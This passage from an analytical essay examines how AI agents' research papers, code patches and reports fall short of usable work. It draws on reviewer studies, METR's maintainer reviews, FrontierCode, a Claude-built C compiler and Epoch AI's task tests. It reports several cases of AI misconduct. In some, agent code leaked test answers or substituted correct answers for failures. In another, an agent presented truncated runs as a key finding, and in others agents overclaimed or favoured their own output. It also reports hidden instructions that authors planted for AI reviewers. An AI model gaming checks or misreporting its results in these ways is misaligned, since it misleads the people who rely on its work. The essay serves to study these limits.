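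Claude Code led Codex by half a point when reviewers saw only the text, but by less than a tenth of a point when they could also see the code. Codex planned only about six experiments per paper and often called its work a pilot study, so its papers were accurate but slight. Kimi Code planned 13 experiments per paper but spent about four hours on each paper, compared with Claude Code's 13 hours, and seems to have promised more than it carried out. On topics that needed GPUs, Codex and Kimi Code scored higher than on other topics when reviewers saw only the text, and lower when they also saw the code. Those fields offer familiar comparisons and plenty of material for figures, but their experiments are harder to run correctly.

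Zhang and colleagues reran the GPU topics with Codex on more powerful processors, but its average score with code and logs was 4.26, slightly below the original 4.51. They concluded that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a top conference. Even the lower scores may be generous, because each agent reviewed its own papers as well as others, and models tend to prefer their own output. However, all three models are from early 2026, and Lee and colleagues' later tests found far fewer false claims from the best new model.

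Authors can also manipulate an AI reviewer. In *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter about AI in science, Torres (2026) points to cases Retraction Watch collected in which published figures contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers.

### When 936 agents review each other

The largest test of agents as reviewers is *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint that Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and more than 40 colleagues released on November 19, 2026. Maier (2026) describes it in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. For 12 weeks, 936 agents in 35 laboratories shared a preprint server and a chat system. About two thirds of the agents used Claude models. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents produced 936 studies, most of them experiments on small language models, and kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported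 numbers to the files behind them.

In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly withdrew or revised their own claims before publication, 32 times in all, often within hours of announcing a result. Only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Other agents recalculated headline findings from the saved files and reproduced every claim they tested.

In the final week, one laboratory founded a journal whose editor and referees were agents. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. Referees who read only the text found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they made the same objection to ten of the 16 corrected versions because those versions openly described the limitation. The agent editor wrote that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". They noticed when a paper mentioned a problem but did not know whether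 the problem was still there.

Reading the code worked much better. During an interruption to the referees' service, the editor opened the code of three waiting submissions and within 15 minutes found a serious fault in each:

- A program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
- A prompt gave the model the functions that it was supposed to discover.
- A script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

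Another agent saw the editor's warning, audited its submission and found that it had leaked the test answers to the model. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and the result was no longer statistically significant, and the agent withdrew the paper.

A guest editor turned 276 criticisms from referees into programs and ran them on the authors' data. The tests overturned the paper's main conclusion for 77 of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major and 24 of the 120 they had called minor. A referee's objection was therefore a useful lead, but even major ones overturned the conclusion only about half the time, and someone had to run the test to find out which did.

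The agents were worse at deciding what correct numbers meant. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof of no effect, although small tests often miss real ones. In one case, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service and interpreted them as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself. Recalculating those figures would have confirmed them without revealing the misinterpretation. Many of the agents also used models from the same family, so they missed the same kinds of errors.

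### Rigour and novelty

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than people's but introduced far fewer new concepts. The evidence is stronger for the finding about new concepts than for the one about rigor.

The finding on rigour comes from a comparison of 202 agent studies with similar human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models, without knowing who wrote each paper, rated the agents' papers about two points higher out of ten for rigour and for keeping claims in line with evidence. They rated the human papers 0.39 points higher for novelty and 0.30 for significance. But these judges read only the text, and all 21 text-only AI judges tested in the same project failed a basic check that used text with its words scrambled. The agents' overall advantage also came entirely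 from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

To assess novelty, the researchers also compared the contents of 125 agent studies of continual learning (teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones) with those of 166 human papers on the subject from major conferences. Of the human papers, 90% contained a new method, phenomenon, test or way of framing the problem, and 76% contained an improvement on the strongest existing method. The figures for the agent studies were 20% and 11%. Most of the agents only diagnosed a problem in an experimental setting they had built themselves.

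This comparison favours people, because the human papers had already passed a selective review and the agents' studies had faced no equivalent filter. The agents also worked in a community that credited negative and positive results equally, which may have made diagnosis more attractive than invention. I doubt either explains the 70-percentage-point gap.

 

In separate controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores converged on an early leader instead of exploring, so adding agents may not produce many more ideas.

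### What each kind of review can detect

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested whether access to logs and code helps an AI auditor find four kinds of fault in research by AI systems. With only the paper, the auditor did little better than chance. With the logs and code, it was much more accurate for all four. One of the faults was running many experiments and reporting only the flattering ones. This can be impossible to see in the paper, but a full log lists the experiments that were left out.

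Access also produces false alarms. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) examines 20 correct programs that an AI auditor had flagged as faulty. On the inputs its complaints suggested, two of the programs disagreed with the reference program and nine did not. The other nine complaints gave no valid input to test. The study separates three jobs a scientist might give an auditor, each of which finds different faults: checking the code, checking that the reported result follows from it, and checking the data.

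| What the reviewer does | What this can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the paper | Sweeping conclusions, missing comparisons, graphs that contradict the text | Experiments that never ran, or that the agent left out |
| Reads the code and logs | Leaked answers, unreported runs, methods that differ from their description | Whether a suspected fault changes the result |
| Reruns the analysis | Numbers that don't follow from the code, conclusions that depend on a fault | Bad data, which gives the same wrong answer again |
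| Examines the data | Overlap between training and test sets, artificial or unsuitable examples | Whether the result is new or useful |

The AI Scientist's workshop paper shows why the data need a separate check. Rerunning its code on the same files would probably have given similar scores, because the overlap was in the files. Judging whether a result is new or useful still takes someone who knows the field, and they need sound numbers to do it properly.

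Agents can make this checking easier than most human authors do, since a scaffold can save every command and result automatically. In Fujimura's system, a reviewer model reruns each study from its records before the agent revises the paper. The reviewer comes from a different model family, which should reduce the blind spots it shares with the agent. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* recommends that journals and conferences require complete logs and code with every AI-generated manuscript.

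## How far is a first draft from usable software or a usable report?

Software maintainers have to keep every change they accept working, unlike conference reviewers, who can forget a paper once they have accepted it. Maintainers therefore want tests that will catch future mistakes, as well as code that works and fits the project.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an early attempt to measure how often agents' code meets that standard. METR gave early-2025 agents 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, after its staff had spent a few hours improving the instructions, mostly the parts about testing and submitting code. Staff then reviewed one randomly chosen run per task by hand, judging whether the project could merge the change (add it to the official code) without substantial extra work. The agents' code often worked but wasn't easy to use as it stood, because it had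 too few tests, broke formatting rules or was poorly written.

### Patches that pass the tests

METR's staff had judged those 18 changes. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the judges were four people who maintain the projects. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems reported in open-source projects. An agent writes a patch for each problem, and a program runs the tests that came with the original human fix.

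The four maintainers came from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 patches that five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written for 95 problems. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them who had written each patch.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure to get an adjusted score. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, for example, it scores 34/68, or 50%. Even with this adjustment, METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. The models' adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores.

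The difference looks even larger when expressed as a time horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes when automatic tests were used to judge its work, but only about eight minutes when maintainers judged it. Both figures are rough because most of the benchmark's problems are short.

Maintainers gave a main reason for most rejections, the most serious being that the patch had bugs or didn't solve the reported problem, even though it passed the tests. Other patches solved the problem but broke something else. The mildest reason was poor code quality, such as long-winded code or code that ignored the project's standards. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of acceptable patches barely rose, but many patches that would once have failed the tests now failed only on quality. The benchmark score therefore improved much more than the number of patches a maintainer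 could use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models in this respect.

METR does not report how long the rejected patches would take to fix, but the maintainers estimated how close each patch was to one they would merge. If patches more than 80% of the way there count as successes, the unadjusted gap between the success rates given by tests and by maintainers shrinks from 35 points to 24. Some of the rejected patches were evidently close, but most of the gap remains.

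METR helped the agents by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests, but put them at a disadvantage by allowing each only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the faults. The gap ranged from 18 points for one project to 43 for another, and the project with the widest gap had only one reviewer, whose strictness may explain part of it. The human fixes changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the 2025 study, so these results are weak evidence about large changes.

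Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers write tests to confirm their own fix, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. METR's maintainers reviewed a small set of patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and would have accepted a patch for only one of those problems. When the tests were wrong in this sample, they were usually too lenient.

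### Would a maintainer merge it today?

All five of those models are now old. The best evidence on current models comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark made by Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presented the first version in June as a test of whether maintainers would merge an agent's work. *FrontierCode 2.0* (Cognition, 2026) describes a harder version, released in October. More than 20 open-source developers built the tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each.

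Many coding benchmarks give the agent exact instructions. In one task that Cognition cites from another benchmark, the agent has to write a faster version of part of a software library. The instructions list which functions to include and which to leave out, describe both hidden checks, and specify how much faster the program must be. Models have become very good at following instructions like these. FrontierCode's instructions are closer to what a busy colleague would write, and the agent has to work out the rest from the project's code.

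Cognition has a group of marking criteria for "thoroughness". For example, an agent told to fix a bug in one part of a program should also fix the same bug in a similar part that the instructions don't mention. Other criteria cover whether the agent reuses the project's existing code, follows the project's conventions, and writes tests that would catch a real bug.

Some criteria are blocking, which means that a patch scores zero if it fails any one of them. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the marking criteria. These are the best results for five of the eight models that Cognition lists:

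| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best in its comparison. The score is an average across patches, not the share that maintainers would merge. Because a patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero and no patch can score above 100%, at least 49.1% of the patches must have passed every blocking criterion. If those patches earned 85% of the available marks on average, about 58% passed. The best model seems to clear the most serious objections at least about half the time, though some of those patches would still need polishing.

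All eight models scored within 11 points of each other on version 1.1, but their scores span 28 points on version 2.0. Cognition made the tasks larger, drew them from more projects and added stricter criteria at the same time, so it is hard to tell which change widened the gap. The reference solutions in version 2.0 change 89% more lines of code on average than those in version 1.1.

FrontierCode's standard may be higher than the one maintainers usually apply. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, and Cognition's checks often found subtle faults in the merged version. In one case, an agent helping with the checks found a security hole. Some human work that maintainers had accepted would probably have lost marks too.

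### A C compiler for $20,000

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether agents could write a large program from nothing, rather than add a small patch to a project that people had already designed. He asked 16 agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. He published the result in February 2026 in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*.

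He asked for a compiler that could build the Linux operating system and produce code for several types of processor. It had to work the same way as GCC, a widely used free compiler, but use no outside software libraries. He specified a few points of internal design and left the rest to the agents, which had no internet access.

A very simple scaffold ran each agent in an endless loop. When one session ended, another began with the same instructions to break the problem into small pieces, track progress, decide what to do next and continue until the compiler was perfect. Agents chose their own jobs, without a lead agent to assign them. An agent claimed a job by adding a small text file to a shared folder, and if two claimed the same job, Git made the second choose another. Some agents had special roles, such as removing duplicate code, writing documentation or criticising the design.

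Carlini put most of his effort into the tests, because an agent working alone will solve whatever problem the tests set, even if it is the wrong one. He collected existing compiler test suites and wrote programs to check whether the compiler could build well-known open-source software. He also adapted the tests to the agents' weaknesses. The agents would spend hours running tests, so he added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Long output filled the context window, so he had the tests print a few lines and save the details in a file. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic checks to stop agents from submitting changes that broke existing features.

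The work was easy to split up while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. Building Linux was harder to split up because it is a single enormous job. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes.

Carlini solved this problem with a new test program that compiled most of Linux's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the resulting system worked, the bug wasn't in that selection. If it failed, the program recompiled some of the selected files with GCC to narrow down the search. Each agent could then look for bugs in different files. Some bugs appeared only when the agents' compiler had built two particular files together, so the agents also had to search for faulty pairs.

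After two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents had read 2 billion tokens, written 140 million, and spent just under $20,000. The compiler they wrote is 100,000 lines long. It can build Linux for three families of processor, as well as large programs such as the database PostgreSQL and the video software FFmpeg, and it can build and run the video game Doom. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

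It was still not finished:

| Part of the project | State at the end |
|---|---|
| Linux for ARM and RISC-V processors | The compiler handles all the C code itself |
| Linux for x86 processors | It calls GCC for some of the code that runs at startup |
| Assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a program | Begun but buggy, so Carlini's demonstration used GCC's |
| Other C software | It builds many projects, but not all |
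| Efficiency of the compiled code | Worse than GCC's with every optimisation switched off |
| Quality of the compiler's own code | Reasonable, but far below an expert's |

The startup code shows how a nearly correct result can be useless. Linux limits this code to 32 kilobytes on x86 processors. The agents' compiler could produce a correct version, but it took up more than 60 kilobytes. Carlini tried hard to fix several of the faults in the table, but the agents' new features and repairs frequently broke things that had worked. He concluded that the project had nearly reached the limit of what the model could do.

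The compiler would suit someone who needs to test an idea about compilers, but not someone who needs to replace GCC. Chris Lattner, the chief designer of the widely used LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) describes him as generally impressed and highlights his point that design and stewardship matter more as AI takes over writing code.

Carlini also had advantages that most projects lack. People have been writing tests for C compilers for decades, and the agents could get a correct answer from GCC whenever they needed one. The $20,000 doesn't include his own time. He used to test companies' software for security weaknesses, and he worries about programmers releasing code that no person has checked. With agents working alone, he writes, "it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done".

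### Rebuilding existing programs

Later models have done well on similar projects. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes a benchmark, developed with METR, in which an agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its code. The agent gets the documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program, which it can run with any command to see what it does. The 25 target programs include tools for compression, cryptography and biology.

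The new program's output has to match the original's exactly. About a third of the tests are hidden from the agent, so memorising the visible answers won't work. Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if the new program passes every test.

In the best-known example, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. This took 14 hours and cost $251 in model usage. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks for the same work. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, and the one they failed was for a rarely used command for editing dates. Under the benchmark's rule this is a failure, but most biologists would never notice the difference. By contrast, METR's maintainers couldn't use some patches that passed every test.

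The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score on the benchmark, 56%, and that every model failed the most complex tasks. The 19-day run cost $2,600. According to Clark (2026), who covered the benchmark's release in July, the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could rebuild only simpler programs, such as a calendar.

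The models had probably seen the code of many of these programs during training, since all of it is public. Epoch AI tested for memorisation and found that agents rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild others they had memorised. Memorisation may have helped, but it doesn't seem to explain most of the results.

MirrorCode tests only part of what a maintainer cares about. The agent never has to guess what a user would want, because the original program defines everything the new one should do. No one judges whether the new code is easy to read or change, so a rebuilt gotree may be finished for a biologist who only wants to run it but still be a first draft for a programmer who has to add a command to the existing 40.

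### Reports, charts and research plans

Most office work has no original program to copy and no tests to run. In its Epoch Automation Reports, Epoch AI studies this kind of work by giving agents tasks that its own staff do regularly. The tasks include designing graphics, planning research projects, analysing data and running small experiments. Staff mark the results by hand against a rubric listing what they would expect from an employee doing the same task. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to an agent.

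*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were the best of six models in October, both averaging 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round in November, again with six models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. No model met the employee standard on any task.

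That last result is partly due to how Epoch AI chooses its tasks. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the October round because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that job. Removing every task that a model can finish leaves only tasks that no model can finish, so the scores describe the harder part of the staff's work. The standard also matters, since in November two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as Epoch AI would expect from a contractor, but not as well as it would expect from an employee.

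The agents did best on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis. They did worse when they had to use judgement or pick up a style from examples. In one task, Claude Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's graphics but still produced a graph cluttered with far too much information. A designer given the same task made a simple chart that a reader could understand at once.

In research planning, agents could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could carry out. In November, Hong found that models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. The models also had trouble picking out the most important findings and preferred their own output to better work by people.

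In the most worrying example, from October, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended before the model could answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models can do. A reader who saw only the finished report might well have believed it.

The Remote Labor Index gives a broader picture by testing agents on real freelance projects, including architecture, video, data analysis and web applications, where the standard is what a paying client would accept. Human judges compare each result with a professional's work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.5% for the best agent when the index began. The newer agents also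 had better scaffolds, so the improvement is not all due to the models. Many of the projects involve pictures, sound or 3D design, so the figure for written research could be quite different.

### Why a score of 65% doesn't leave 35% of the work

Hong and colleagues warn that the agents may be meeting the easier items on the list, so an agent that scores 65% may have done less than 65% of the job, and one that scores 82% may still have more than a fifth of it left.

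Suppose that an employee would take 20 hours to run a small experiment and write a report about it, and that the rubric has 20 items of equal weight. An agent's draft meets 13 of them, which is 65%. In this invented example, the employee's time is spread very unevenly over the items:

| Part of the job | Items met | Employee's hours for this part | Hours to redo what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
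| Collecting data and writing code | 8 of 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Charts and formatting | 4 of 5 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Designing the experiment | 1 of 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Interpreting the results | 0 of 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 13 of 20 | 20 | 12.4 |

The draft scores 65%, but 62% of the labour remains. If the seven missing items had all been in the first two rows, the score would be the same, but redoing them would take only about three hours, or 16% of the labour. Even a draft that scored 80%, missing only the four items on interpretation, would leave 40% of the labour.

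These figures also exclude the work of finding out which items are missing. Epoch AI's staff did this by marking each draft carefully, and anyone using such a draft has to do something similar. They have to check the 13 good items as well as the seven bad ones, because the wording is equally confident for all of them.

Correcting one part can also require redoing another. In the invented example, a better experiment would produce new data, so somebody would have to run the code again and redraw the charts that had already passed. In GPT-6 Astra's experiment, raising the output limit takes a few seconds, but somebody then has to repeat the failed runs, redo the analysis, and replace the report's main finding.

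The remaining work can also be smaller than the score suggests, as it was for the version of gotree that counted as a failure because of one test. The total for any draft is roughly:

human time = writing the instructions + checking the draft + repairing faults + redoing whatever depended on them

A draft saves time only if this total is less than the person would have needed without the agent. Sometimes it's quicker to throw the draft away. Most of the work in designing a simple chart is deciding what to leave out, and a designer given Claude Fable 5.1's cluttered graph would still have to make nearly all of those decisions.

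## Why is the last part of the work hard to automate?

Programmers knew long before AI agents that a project can look almost finished and still need a lot of work. Tom Cargill of Bell Labs joked that the first 90% of the code takes up 90% of the development time, and the last 10% takes up "the other 90 percent". Jon Bentley printed this as the "Rule of Credibility" in *Bumper-Sticker Computer Science* (1985), a magazine column of programmers' sayings. That name didn't catch on, according to *Ninety-Ninety Rule*, a dictionary entry titled with the name programmers use now.

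Under the ninety-ninety rule, the first 90 percent of the code takes 90 percent of the planned time, and the last 10 percent takes another 90 percent. The project therefore takes nearly twice as long as planned, and a line in the last tenth takes, on average, nine times as long to write as an earlier one.

Karpathy, who released autoresearch and once led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, made a related claim in a 2025 interview. He said that each additional "nine" of reliability takes about as much work as the last, which he calls the "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and one that works 99% of the time has two. A demonstration that works 90% of the time is therefore only a quarter of the way to a product that has to work 99.99% of the time. Karpathy thought his team had achieved two or three nines in five years. He had taken a faultless ride in a self-driving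 car in about 2014, and more than ten years later he still didn't consider the problem solved.

Both rules come from experience, and Bentley told his readers to take every saying in the column with a grain of salt. Cargill's rule is about missing parts, while Karpathy's is about parts that work most of the time. An agent's first draft can have both problems, and neither rule explains why they take so much work to fix.

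### Errors that compound

Suppose a task has 100 steps, an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance that all 100 steps succeed is 0.99^100, or 37%. If the agent's success rate per step rises to 99.9%, the chance is 90%.

The philosopher Toby Ord applied this idea to METR's time horizons in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

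p(t) = 2^(−t / T50)

where T50 is the agent's 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 5.2 hours and a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes. The formula may also explain the march of nines. After the first two nines, each extra nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten. If horizons double at a steady pace, they always take the same time to grow tenfold, so each extra nine takes that long too. That is about two years at the seven-month doubling time METR first measured, and about one year at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months.

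But a mistake ruins a task only if nobody corrects it. If the agent in the first example corrects nine out of ten mistakes, its effective reliability per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and it completes the task 90% of the time instead of 37%. Ord's formula fitted the early data fairly well, which he took as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

People seem to recover from mistakes better than AI agents do. In METR's data, people completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours. With a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight times an hour and a half, so the chance is one half to the eighth power.) Ord notes that a mix of stronger and weaker people could produce some of this effect.

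He has since changed his mind about agents. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds one number, k, to the formula:

p(t) = 2^(−(t / T50)^k)

If k is 1, this is the original formula. If k is less than 1, the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, usually around 0.6. For people it was about 0.37. Newer models had lower failure rates overall, but k hardly changed.

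Measured 80% horizons mostly lie between the two formulas. The table's GPT-5 figures come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. The measured horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, comes from Blockchain News' *claude mythos hits 3 hour metr horizon*. The table uses an assumed 50% horizon of 16 hours for Mythos Preview, the most METR could then measure reliably.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if k = 1 | 80% horizon if k = 0.6 | Measured 80% horizon |
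|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 9 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 21 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 hours | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

With k at 0.6, an agent with a 16-hour horizon has a 20% chance of completing a 64-hour task, compared with 6% under the original formula, but its 99% horizon falls from 14 minutes to 50 seconds. The 50-second figure is unreliable. METR's own S-shaped curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long, so Ord calls these horizons "deeply uncertain".

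Repeated attempts are a better test of whether accidents along the way explain most failures. If accidents did, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a task would fail all six of METR's attempts only one time in 64. But GPT-5 failed every attempt on about a third of the tasks near its horizon. In Drew Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model, too, one agent's attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, even after the model accounts for the task's difficulty. Many failures therefore happen because the agent can't do something the task requires, and it will probably fail again on the next attempt.

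The falling failure rate in METR's data doesn't show that agents become more reliable during a run, because the data compare short tasks with long ones and don't follow the early and late hours of a single run. A mixture of tasks that an agent can and can't do would produce the same curve. The forum post *on economics of a s i agents* argues that dividing a long plan among several agents is worse than letting one agent retry, because each new agent starts again at the high early failure rate. That would follow if agents did become more reliable during a run. But AiScientist's specialists did well as long as they could read one another's files.

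### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Suppose someone asks an agent to merge two lists of customers and remove the duplicates. They probably also want it to keep the original files, recognise that "J. Smith" and "Jane Smith" at the same address may be one person, and keep separate records for two people who merely share a name. They left these requirements out of the instructions because a colleague would know them, or because they hadn't thought about them.

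METR designs its tasks so that the agents and the people it times have the same information, but most real work depends on earlier conversations, familiarity with the project and knowledge that nobody has put into words. Bentley's column with Cargill's rule also includes an estimate by Mary Shaw of Carnegie Mellon University that less than 10% of a system's code serves its apparent purpose. The rest handles input and output, checks data and does other housekeeping. A short specification usually describes the apparent purpose and leaves the agent to work out the housekeeping.

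A draft that misses a few requirements can be unusable. If a job has ten unwritten requirements and an agent has an independent 80% chance of guessing each one, it has an 11% chance of satisfying all ten. If the person assigning the job writes down five of them, and the agent always follows those, the chance rises to 33%.

The software results fit this explanation well. When Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree almost perfectly, it could run the original program to find out what any command should do. Maintainers rejected about half of the patches that passed their projects' tests, in some cases because the code didn't follow the project's standards.

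But agents often miss requirements that people have written down. In *Into the Unknown*, agents received every condition the scientists had set, but none of the 135 papers they wrote met all of them. The agents in the shadow evaluations exceeded a page limit stated in their instructions. Writing down every requirement would therefore solve only part of the problem.

A specification is also hard to write. People often discover a requirement only when they see a draft that violates it. In Bentley's column, Brian Kernighan observed that "each new user of a new system uncovers a new class of bugs", and Mark Ardis contributed the rule that nobody can understand a specification longer than a page. An agent can read a much longer one, but the person still has to write it, check it for contradictions and keep it up to date. For a small job, doing the work may be quicker than specifying it.

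### Weak feedback on quality

Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. This works best when a program can score each attempt. It is harder to use when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

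Short experiments provide far more feedback than long research projects. Autoresearch scores a trial every five minutes, so one GPU can produce more than 100,000 scores in a year, whereas a research direction that takes a year to evaluate produces only one. Fast feedback may also measure the wrong thing. If a training task gives full marks to any program that passes the tests, a model gets no extra reward for making the program easy to maintain.

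METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The update also found that the best models could complete software tasks that take a person about a week. One would expect such a large difference between the two kinds of work if progress depends on having something to score. However, METR's staff may be unusually hard to please about test design, and two tasks are a small sample of work that depends on judgement.

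Feedback matters during a run as well as in training. An agent that reviews its own draft gets an opinion, which is much less useful than a score for deciding whether the last change helped. The agents in the shadow evaluations went through many rounds of review but had no reliable way to tell which objections were fatal.

Training can still improve qualities that tests don't measure. In the maintainers' reviews, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on earlier models mainly in code quality. Developers can have people or other models grade the work, although a model trained this way may learn to please its graders.

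### Knowing when to give up

The first version of a difficult project is often wrong in some basic way. Fred Brooks, who wrote a classic book on managing software projects, advised in Bentley's column, "Plan to throw one away, you will anyhow." An agent loses less time than a person by starting over, because it can write another version in a few hours, but it still has to recognise when to do so.

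Agents can give up on an idea too early or pursue it for too long. Claude Fable 5.1 gave up on SDPO, a training method that works, after several bad experiments. Safdar and Saadeldin's image-recognition agent proposed another variation of an idea after noting that it should move on. Telling agents to be more persistent would have helped the first agent but made the second one worse.

To decide well, an agent has to know how much a failed test proves. Suppose that it thinks an idea has a 30% chance of being sound. It runs a quick test that succeeds 30% of the time if the idea is sound and 5% of the time if it isn't. If the test fails, the chance that the idea is sound becomes

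(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 24%

The agent has learned very little from the failure and should usually run a better test before moving on. If the idea had failed a thorough test that detects sound ideas 90% of the time, the chance that it was sound would have fallen to about 4%. The detector agent in the shadow evaluations rejected six approaches in 14 hours, which suggests that it treated quick tests as thorough. A bug in the experiment makes a failed test even less informative, and new methods are particularly likely to have bugs.

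Agents choose better when they have a reliable score. Arbor's coordinator, for example, changed direction successfully in the web-search task, although its scaffold also made it record a lesson from each failure. Weak feedback may therefore partly explain why agents judge poorly when to stop, though Safdar and Saadeldin's agent had a clear score and still got stuck.

### When one weak part spoils the whole

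In 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed, although almost everything else on board was working. The economist Michael Kremer named a 1993 model of production after it. A simple version of the model gives each of the n parts of a job a quality q between 0 and 1 and multiplies them:

value = q1 × q2 × ... × qn

Suppose a research project has seven parts, from choosing the question to checking the paper. An agent does six of them at a quality of 0.95 and designs the experiment at a quality of 0.4. If these qualities multiply, the overall quality is 0.29, even though the average of 0.87 makes the project look nearly finished. Raising one of the six good parts from 0.95 to 0.99 lifts the product only to 0.31, while raising the design to 0.8 doubles it to 0.59.

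The arithmetic in Kremer's model resembles that of compounding error, but the cause of failure can be different. In Ord's original formula, failures are accidents that can happen at any point, whereas in Kremer's model the result can be poor even if every step went as the agent intended, because one part was never good enough. If the agent is bad at designing experiments, for example, running it again would produce another paper with a badly designed experiment.

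In this model, skill at one part also becomes more valuable as the other parts improve. Raising the design from 0.4 to 0.8 adds less than 0.01 to the product if the other six parts each have a quality of 0.5, but the same improvement adds 0.29 if they are each at 0.95. A person who can design good experiments therefore gains more from working with a strong agent than with a weak one, as long as the agent can't design them itself.

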